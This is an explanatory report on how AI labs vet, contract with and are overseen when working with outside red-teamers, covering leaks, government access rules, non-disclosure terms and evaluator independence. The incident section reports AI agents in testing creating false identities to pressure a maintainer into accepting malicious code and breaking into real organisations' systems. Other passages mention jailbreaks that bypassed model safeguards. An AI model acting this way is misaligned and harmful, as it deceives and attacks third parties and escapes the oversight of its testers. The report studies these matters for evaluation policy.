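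As far as anyone knows, neither man was a spy when he was hired, so even a perfect investigation then would have found nothing. Agencies needed to notice what changed later. Ames, for instance, paid about half a million dollars in cash for a house, far more than his salary could cover. Agencies now run automated searches on people who hold clearances to try to catch such changes sooner, but someone who hides the money well may still escape detection.

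Two famous failures are not enough to show that clearances are ineffective, because nobody can count the spies who failed an investigation or decided not to risk one. ClearanceJobs reports that about 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in continuous vetting, roughly a quarter of the total. The system therefore covers around four million people, and very few of them turn out to be spies.

Labs also face a somewhat different problem from the CIA's, because an outside tester may have access for only two weeks. That leaves less time for an honest person to turn to theft because of debts or grievances, but it is plenty of time to copy a file. A clearance is better evidence of the biosecurity specialist's honesty than anything the lab could collect before its launch, but it is weaker evidence of how she handles a laptop full of test results.

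### Leaks by people with permission

In February 2023, Meta gave LLaMA, a new language model, to outside researchers whose applications it had approved. The complete model, including the weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, where anyone could download it. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, since Meta never intended to publish the model, although whoever uploaded the files presumably did so deliberately.

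Better vetting might have excluded the person who uploaded the weights of Meta's model, if there was anything in their past to find. But Meta had also given approved researchers the weights themselves, so any one of them could leak the model, and nobody could undo the leak. If the researchers had used the model on Meta's own computers, they could have leaked its answers and their opinions of it, but they would have had no weights to upload.

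In April 2026, members of a private Discord chat reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that they were using it on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The reports describe unauthorised use of the model and no theft of its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline.

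SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the contractor's job was to evaluate Anthropic's models, which would make this a misuse of a tester's credentials. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report about "one of our third-party vendor environments", and said it had no sign that the activity had spread further. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) also refers only to a contractor-linked system, so the contractor's role as an evaluator is likely but not certain.

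It is hard to think of a vetting check that would have excluded the contractor who apparently let friends use access meant for work. Vetting looks for things like crimes, debts and foreign ties. Belonging to a chat group of AI enthusiasts is none of these, and many good red-teamers belong to one. Restricting the contractor's login to the assigned models would presumably have helped more.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If each tester has a chance *p* of leaking something, and the testers act independently, the chance that none of *n* testers leaks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

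1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.5%, again an invented figure. With 20 testers, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%. With 200, it is about 63%. With 2,000, it is still about 63% even if *p* is only 0.05%.

Vetting can lower *p*, but only the part that comes from bad intentions. Suppose that half of the 0.5% comes from malice and half from mistakes, and that the lab's check again catches half of the malicious people. Then *p* falls to 0.375%, and the chance of a leak among 200 testers falls from 63% to about 53%. A lab that wants a large and varied team can also limit what each tester is able to leak, which the formula ignores because it treats all leaks as equal. Giving 200 people a chat window may well be less dangerous than giving five people the weights.

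### Accidents that no background check would prevent

In July 2026, AI agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to attack real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. To measure the most the models could do, the institute gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the exercise.

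In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other 2. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm, but says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour would be under other conditions.

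The agents had internet access by design, so they did not break out of their test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction. AISI also had no system for watching the tests as they ran. The behaviour began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. The team shut down all the runs within about an hour.

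AISI is a government body, so its staff presumably pass government checks, but those checks don't examine whether a tester's network blocks outgoing traffic. Hurel and colleagues' seven categories would not have prompted anyone to check this either. Their report mentions misbehaviour by models but limits its analysis to risks that people cause or amplify. It came out in May 2026, and by the end of July this gap looked considerably more important.

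Private testing companies had similar accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet from or through an outside company's test environment and got into the systems of three real organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment online.

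OpenAI disclosed a similar case at Irregular, a company that specialises in cybersecurity evaluations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* reports that OpenAI's models mistakenly had internet access and broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

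Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta involved the same testing vendor, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026). A lab that relies on a few familiar organisations has fewer people to check, but it may assume that an experienced partner needs less supervision. When several labs use the same partner, one bad habit can affect all of them. The leak formula does not account for this because it assumes that testers fail independently.

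### Which threats depend on the tester

A tester's character matters most when the concern is deliberate harm and the tester has deep access to the model. A tester who can copy the weights can sell them, one who can change the model can plant a backdoor, and one who has seen the training data and methods can take that knowledge to a competitor. For such access, a long investigation may be justified even if it excludes some good people.

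Character also matters for information hazards, because a tester has to know the dangerous finding to report it, and the lab must trust her to tell nobody else. Safety bypass is unusual because the lab has often asked the tester to produce jailbreaks, so the danger is what she does with them afterwards.

Preventing credential compromise and access persistence depends mainly on a lab's systems. A thief can steal an honest person's password as easily as a dishonest person's, and automatic account expiry ends access for both. Network controls likewise determine whether agents can attack real websites. Accidental exposure depends on both systems and people. Careful people make fewer mistakes, but a clean criminal record is poor evidence that someone stores files carefully, and a short practical test would probably be better. When Hurel and colleagues match security measures to threats, they list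 screening of people or organisations explicitly against only two, model theft and weaponisation, by which they mean using a model to do real harm.

How much a lab needs to know about a tester depends partly on decisions it has made about its systems. The sociologist wants to question a checkpoint with its safeguards on. An identity check, a cap on queries and a login that expires on launch day would deal with most of what he could do wrong, and none of them takes eight months. The biosecurity specialist needs the helpful-only model, so the lab has far more reason to look into her background, and even then it would need to check where she keeps her notes.

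## When governments decide who may test

Until 2026, a lab could usually give the sociologist chat access to an unreleased model if it wanted to. That year the US government began to take part in these decisions, through agreements with labs, an executive order, private requests and one ban. The criteria for whom to trust differed among these measures, and were different again in the European Union, which already had a law on the subject.

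| Rule | Date | Test of trust |
|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements with five labs | May 2026 | A government role, plus a clearance for classified work |
| Early US government preview of powerful models | June 2026 | First place in the queue |
| "Trusted partner" list | June 2026 onwards | Selection by the government and the lab, with no published criteria |
| Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June 2026 | Citizenship |
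| Reported request for US review before British tests | September 2026 | Place in the queue, by country |
| EU AI Act | Powers in use from August 2026 | A legal mandate, set out in a published law |

### Testing by agreement and by executive order

The US Commerce Department tests AI models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. By then it had run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Labs also give CAISI versions of their models with weaker safeguards. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, which presumably rules out anyone without a clearance, however good they are at finding flaws.

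CAISI answers to whichever administration is in power, not to the labs. It first signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Without published reports, readers can't compare CAISI's account of a model with the developer's, as they can compare SecureBio's with OpenAI's.

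On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which offers the government early access to the most capable models. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

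The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licences for new models. The order also makes the government's access subject to protections against insider leaks, so officials who test a model are supposed to meet security conditions too.

Thirty days is long for outside testing, slightly longer than even METR had with GPT-5. A draft in May allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

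The threshold concerns only hacking, so the order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen. The review also applies only to closed models, whose developers control access to them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The NSA's deputy director said in August that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

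### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon it received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

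Citizenship is a much cruder test of trust than a clearance. If the biosecurity specialist were British, the directive would have barred her even with a British clearance, while an American whom nobody had checked would have remained eligible. The directive also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom may have built or attacked the safeguards in question. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped red-team those safeguards before the launch, but Anthropic mentioned no exception for allied governments.

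The dispute was about a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon had found. It made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Most of the public detail about the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it was minor.

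The government was more concerned. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* quotes Trump adviser David Sacks accusing Anthropic of putting "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". It also cites press reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued his case to officials in three phone calls but failed to convince them.

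The ban ended in stages. On 26 June the government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for vetted users, still had to wait for Mythos 5.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. It also promised to expand the government's early access to future models and their safeguards, and to have its technical staff work alongside the official testers.

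In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) describes a letter from Lutnick, seen by Reuters, listing Anthropic's commitments: to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic did not keep them.

The flaw had little to do with citizenship, since a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. Officials probably turned to export controls, which are designed to keep technology from foreigners, because the executive order, then ten days old, did not authorise the government to block a release. Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases but wanted it to act through a transparent process set out in law.

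### Who counts as a trusted partner

The government soon asked for limits before a release as well. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 25 June 2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first such request before a launch. OpenAI complied but said the arrangement should not become "the long-term default", according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*.

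In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for the partner lists of their cyber programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* relays that report and a denial from a White House official, who said that companies take part by choice and that the government does not "provide approvals" for releases. But when Lutnick announced the end of the June ban, he said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted by Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A company may also hesitate to refuse a voluntary request from a government that has just forced a competitor to withdraw its newest models.

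The executive order presents early access for trusted partners as a way to protect critical infrastructure, so the list seems to be meant more for defenders than for testers. A bank that wants to repair its software has an obvious claim to be on it. The order does not specify whether METR or SecureBio would also need to be listed, or whether a lab may let them start before the government finishes its review. If they have to wait, their findings may come too late for the lab to act on them.

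Companies that want to join the list don't know what would qualify them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the list has no public criteria, so eligibility can't be properly assessed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* says membership may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

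The rest of the framework is also hard to examine. The executive order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to design it. A few days later, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that officials and companies were working on safety measures in secret and that lawmakers had attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc".

On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies over the undisclosed framework (*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Critics, including the advocacy group Protect Democracy, allege that secrecy could hide manipulation or corruption. According to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), organisations from the left and the right also asked in an open letter for the framework's release, warning that the public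 would lose trust in a system with no accountability.

### Britain's place in the queue

Leading labs have voluntarily let AISI test their models before release since the British government set it up in 2023. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out, as Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time.

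Several parts of the story are confirmed. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed that report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

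Other parts rest on press reports. Politico traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. Anthropic declined to comment. The request would explain why AISI did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, but this remains an inference without Anthropic's confirmation. Early coverage described the omission as the company's own decision. For example, Ticong (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had "declined" to let AISI test the model.

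The motive is even less certain. A senior US official told Politico that the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing models with partners, and that this had been US policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". If so, OpenAI may simply have shown Astra to the US government first. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy think tank, suspects a broader motive. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. McBride is an outside analyst, but the June ban makes his reading plausible.

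Having to test second can matter nearly as much as being excluded. Suppose a lab has 35 days between finishing a model and launching it, and the US government takes the full 30 days for its review. An institute that has to wait gets 5 days instead of the 35 it would have had if both had tested at the same time. AISI has worked with less time than that, so a short delay doesn't necessarily make its tests useless. But if the US review overruns by a week and the lab keeps its launch date, AISI has no time to test before release.

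On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI would keep its early access and that he was "very confident" it could test the latest models (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026). When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

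AISI has clearly had deep access to OpenAI's models since then. It has published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, with the model's cyber safeguards off, though such tests can also take place after a launch. There is less evidence of deep access to Anthropic's models. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examines why Mythos 5 tried to attack an open-source project during AISI's July tests, but AISI already had that older model. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access to Mythos 5.1 as limited to "a small set of vetted organizations", which may or may not include AISI.

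### Why a state might choose well

Governments know things about threats that labs don't. An NSA analyst may know which weaknesses foreign hackers are exploiting and which government networks have them. She can check whether a model would help with those attacks, while a private red-teamer has to guess. There is also a case for keeping the threshold secret. If it were public, a rival could learn which abilities worry the United States most, and a lab could tune a model to score just below the threshold.

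Theft by a rival state is another serious concern. Sobhan reports that US officials worry about military and intelligence agencies in China and Russia misusing advanced models, and that the director of the CIA has compared the most capable models to nuclear weapons. Every additional testing organisation brings its own staff, networks and contractors, and the US government has less control over organisations abroad. AISI's July accident happened in a friendly country with a well-funded institute. Whether the accident influenced the White House's request in September is unknown.

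Securing American systems first also has some logic. If a new model can find flaws in the software hospitals and banks use, a few weeks' head start lets defenders fix some of them. But British hospitals use the same software, so this is a better argument for giving defenders an early preview than for making allies wait.

Feffer and colleagues pointed out that outside testers often lack the power to block a release. The US government, by contrast, got Anthropic to withdraw two models on the day it sent a letter. Many critics of voluntary testing want outsiders to have that power, although they would probably have wanted it used over a more serious flaw and with a clearer explanation.

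### What a national filter leaves out

A citizenship rule excludes every foreign expert, and a clearance requirement excludes most. An American team could hire excellent hackers and still have nobody like the Kenyan researchers who took part in the 2025 international exercise. Excluding Britain's institute is a bigger loss in the near term because it removes experienced people and existing tests. Bloomberg describes the institute as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models.

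Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, and that no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that research centres with long-term government funding, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the NSA's standards. Cleared agencies would keep the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners.

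These centres have the advantage of not needing money from AI developers, but they depend on the government, and the proposal counts their existing work for the same agencies in their favour. They might well catch technical errors, but they are less likely to question what the agencies have chosen to measure. Publishing the criteria seems the more valuable half of the proposal, because a rejected applicant could then point to the criteria it had met.

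*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, warns of capture, meaning that governments could come to shape what labs offer because each lab negotiates alone and has no shared standard to appeal to. A place near the front of the queue can also help a company win government contracts. So a lab has reasons to please the officials who review its models, much as a tester has reasons to please a lab that might hire them again.

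The narrowing of purpose may matter most for viewpoint diversity. Hurel observes that government testing bodies have moved from "safety" towards "security", in Britain's case by changing the institute's name. The executive order goes further, limiting its tests to hacking. The people designing those tests have little reason to ask how a small clinic might misuse a chatbot, so the sociologist would be out of place even if he were an American with a clearance. A lab could still invite him separately, but if state reviews take up the weeks before a launch and the staff who support testers, he may be the first tester it drops.

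### Published powers in the European Union

Under Articles 91 and 92 of the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models for the European Commission, can request information and documents from developers and evaluate the models itself or have independent experts do so. According to RUSI's Hurel, the key difference from the American order is that these powers rest on a published law, while the order relies on a classified threshold and criteria that outsiders can't see. A developer that objects to a European request can at least argue about what the law allows.

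The provision for independent experts is especially useful because it lets a regulator bring in people a lab would not have invited. How varied those experts are will depend on whom the AI Office appoints.

Legal powers don't guarantee good access, though. Hurel notes that labs are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is also their regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. In September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, still had no access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web, citing Bloomberg. ENISA is separate from the AI Office and can't use its powers. Even the AI Office might have struggled to get access, because it is doubtful that the Act covers a model that only American organisations are allowed to use.

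## How confidentiality terms and dependence on the lab shape findings

Labs usually ask outside testers to sign a non-disclosure agreement before seeing a model. The agreement determines what testers may later say about the model, and to whom. These agreements are rarely public, but in November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with the organisations that assess its models before release.

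### What OpenAI's testers agree to

The excerpts seem to come from at least two kinds of contract. The tester is a "Supplier" in one and a "Researcher" in another, and has more freedom under the second.

Under the supplier terms, confidential information includes almost anything a tester learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology, as well as the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. The terms exempt information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that she lawfully got from someone else.

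A supplier may use her work for non-commercial research, teaching or academic publication, but she needs OpenAI's advance permission to disclose confidential information and its written approval before she publishes or discloses anything.

OpenAI's terms make confidential everything that a non-public model produces and everything a tester discovers by using one. They define a non-public model as any model, version or snapshot that OpenAI has not released by the date the tester wants to publish. If a tester works on three checkpoints and OpenAI releases only the last, this rule no longer covers her findings from that one, but it still covers her findings from the first two. It also covers findings from a helpful-only model, which the public never gets. If SecureBio's contract uses the same definition, the rule would also cover its discovery that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra had almost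 stopped refusing one dangerous task.

Under the researcher terms, testers must keep information confidential for two years after OpenAI shares it, and must keep trade secrets confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A tester who learned something about o1-preview in September 2024 would have had to wait until autumn 2026 to discuss it, by which time OpenAI's newest models belonged to the GPT-6 family.

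The researcher terms also allow noncommercial academic work on the public version of a model without OpenAI's written approval, but results from unreleased versions still need that approval. If a law or court order requires disclosure, the researcher may comply, but she must try to limit what she reveals and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

The table shows whom the biosecurity specialist could tell under these terms if she found a serious flaw in a checkpoint ten days before launch.

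| Whom she wants to tell | Before launch | After launch, if the public version has the same flaw |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Another lab whose model may have the flaw | Only with OpenAI's permission | As before, though she may cite published research |
| A government institute | With permission, or if a law requires it | As before, though she may cite published research |
| The public | Only with written approval | Supplier: only with written approval. Researcher: yes, in noncommercial research on the public version |

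Whistleblower laws may give the red-teamer further rights, depending on where she lives. The published excerpts set no deadline for OpenAI's answer and provide no appeal if it refuses, although the full contracts may do both. Someone who signed nothing could find the same flaw in the public model and post it online immediately, while the red-teamer who found it first could still be barred from discussing it.

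### Why labs want to approve what testers publish

Labs have good reasons for some confidentiality terms. Ahmad and colleagues point out that exposing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse, and they recommend tight control of information and responsible disclosure. If a tester publishes a working attack before the lab has fixed the flaw, attackers can use it.

Trade secrets are another reason for confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company prefers to show this material to evaluators, who then share their evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. This is probably the best argument for confidentiality, because without it labs would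 show testers less, and the testers' reports would be freer but less well informed.

OpenAI also reviews publications for factual accuracy. A tester who has had a model for a week can easily mistake a bug in her own software for a property of the model, and the lab's engineers may be the only people able to notice the error.

A lab can contain information hazards, protect trade secrets and ensure accuracy without a general right to approve what red-teamers publish. For an information hazard, it needs to delay publication and keep the step-by-step method out of the report. For a trade secret, it needs to remove particular details. For accuracy, a right to comment before publication and reply afterwards would be enough. A general right of approval would serve all three purposes, but it would also let the lab block a report for being embarrassing.

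There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done so. The company lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular that were published after its review. But outsiders can't know how many reports testers abandoned, or how many sentences they left out because they expected an objection.

### Terms that other testers have disclosed

METR's terms have varied. In its 2025 report on GPT-5, METR noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, which METR said was not true of any other report on its website.

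METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had looser terms. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then decide which of its non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose, but it had no editorial control over the public report.

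Anthropic had more power over a review that METR staff published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed the whole review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not change its conclusions.

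For a larger study in November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information.

| Work | What the lab could do | What readers learned about the lab's changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published contract terms | Withhold approval for publication | Depends on what OpenAI lets the tester disclose |
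| METR's report on four companies | Withhold permission to disclose non-public evidence | No further redactions mattered to the conclusions, except where noted |
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Veto or redact anything | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| METR's November study of Anthropic | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

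The right to disclose that material was redacted seems to be the most valuable term here, and it places little burden on the lab. Without that disclosure, readers will take the report as complete and won't know to trust its conclusion less.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. Readers would then notice if no result was reported for a claim.

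A government tester that doesn't need a lab's approval to publish may still need a minister's or an official's. US officials, for example, reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reports.

### Nathan Labenz and the Sora artists

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and podcast host, joined the red team for GPT-4 in 2022 after his company had tried the model as an early customer. He told his story in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive.

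By his account, Labenz worked on the model almost full time for two months. The first version he received would help with nearly anything, and when OpenAI gave him one that was supposed to refuse harmful requests, he got around its safeguards with simple techniques. He thought the red team was getting little guidance and many of its members were doing little. After asking a few people he trusted for advice, he took his concerns to a member of OpenAI's board, who had not yet tried the model. OpenAI then removed him from the project, and he gathered that his conversations with outsiders were the reason.

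OpenAI does not appear to have given a detailed public reply, so the account comes from one side, although Labenz added that OpenAI's later conduct, including its launch of GPT-4, had reassured him. If he described an unreleased model to others without permission, most labs would have removed him, and the contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 would forbid it. But a worried tester also needs someone to consult. Labenz doubted the people running the project, and he had no independent adviser whom OpenAI had cleared to hear about the model. Legal safe harbours, which would protect testers who act in good faith, are one proposed answer.

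OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access to Sora, its unreleased video generator. On 26 November 2024, some of them put a tool on the website Hugging Face that let anyone make videos with Sora. In an open letter, they accused OpenAI of using artists for unpaid bug testing and publicity, and objected that the company had to approve every video before they could share it.

OpenAI closed access after about three hours and suspended it for all the artists, including those who had nothing to do with the protest. A spokesperson said participation was voluntary and nobody had to provide feedback or use the tool. The company also said the artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on first.

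The artists did not claim that OpenAI had suppressed a safety finding, so the case is weak evidence that contracts hide flaws. It is better evidence that strict terms can provoke the breaches they are meant to prevent. The artists had to ask permission to show their own videos, which gave some of them a reason to break all the rules at once. A background check would have had difficulty predicting that.

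### Four routes from dependence to bias

Contracts restrict what testers may publish, but trusted-insider bias can arise even without such restrictions. Dependence on a lab could produce this bias in four ways.

A lab's choice of testers can make its findings milder even when every tester is honest. Some evaluators call a risk serious only when they have strong proof, while others do so on a few worrying signs. If a lab keeps choosing the first group because they seem more rigorous, its published results will tend to be reassuring.

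Suppose a tester has a 90% chance of another invitation after each project. She can expect nine more projects on average (0.9 ÷ 0.1). If she believes that blunt reports would cut the chance to 80%, the expected number falls to four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). This ten-point drop would more than halve her expected future work with the lab, and merely suspecting it would happen gives her a reason to soften her reports.

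Unpaid testers can also depend on the lab, because early access can give them the unfair advantage that worries Ahmad and colleagues. An academic could have a paper ready on launch day, and a company could start building a product months before its rivals. Anyone who benefits in this way has a reason to keep the lab happy.

OpenAI's promise never to make payment depend on results rules out the crudest kind of influence. But testers still have an interest in getting the next contract, and funding can cause problems even when nobody alters a result.

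The dispute over FrontierMath is an example. Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced this set of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved no more than 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

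Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had used a different version of the model, more computing power and a somewhat different set of problems, so the discrepancy does not prove cheating. But the secrecy gave outsiders less reason to believe OpenAI's result, even though it may have been sound.

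People who trained together, live together and expect to work for one another may find the same arguments convincing even if they feel no pressure to agree. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

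Jobs strengthen the ties between outside red-teamers and the lab. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's disclosure that a member of its November team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This review is a sensible precaution against a financial conflict, but it would do less to counter a shared outlook. Intelligence agencies have long had a similar problem with conformity among analysts.

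Disclosure can reveal a lab's payments and job offers to red-teamers, but the lab would also have to publish the names of people it turned down before anyone could study whom it picks.

### The factory auditors of Gujarat

The strongest evidence that dependence can distort an inspection comes from factories in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with Gujarat's environmental regulator. The law required certain plants to commission pollution audits. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who sent a report to the regulator.

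The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so the plants could not choose.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent technical staff to repeat about 20% of the auditors' readings, without telling the auditors which ones.
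- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate air pollution. The researchers' own measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were suspiciously clustered just below the limit.

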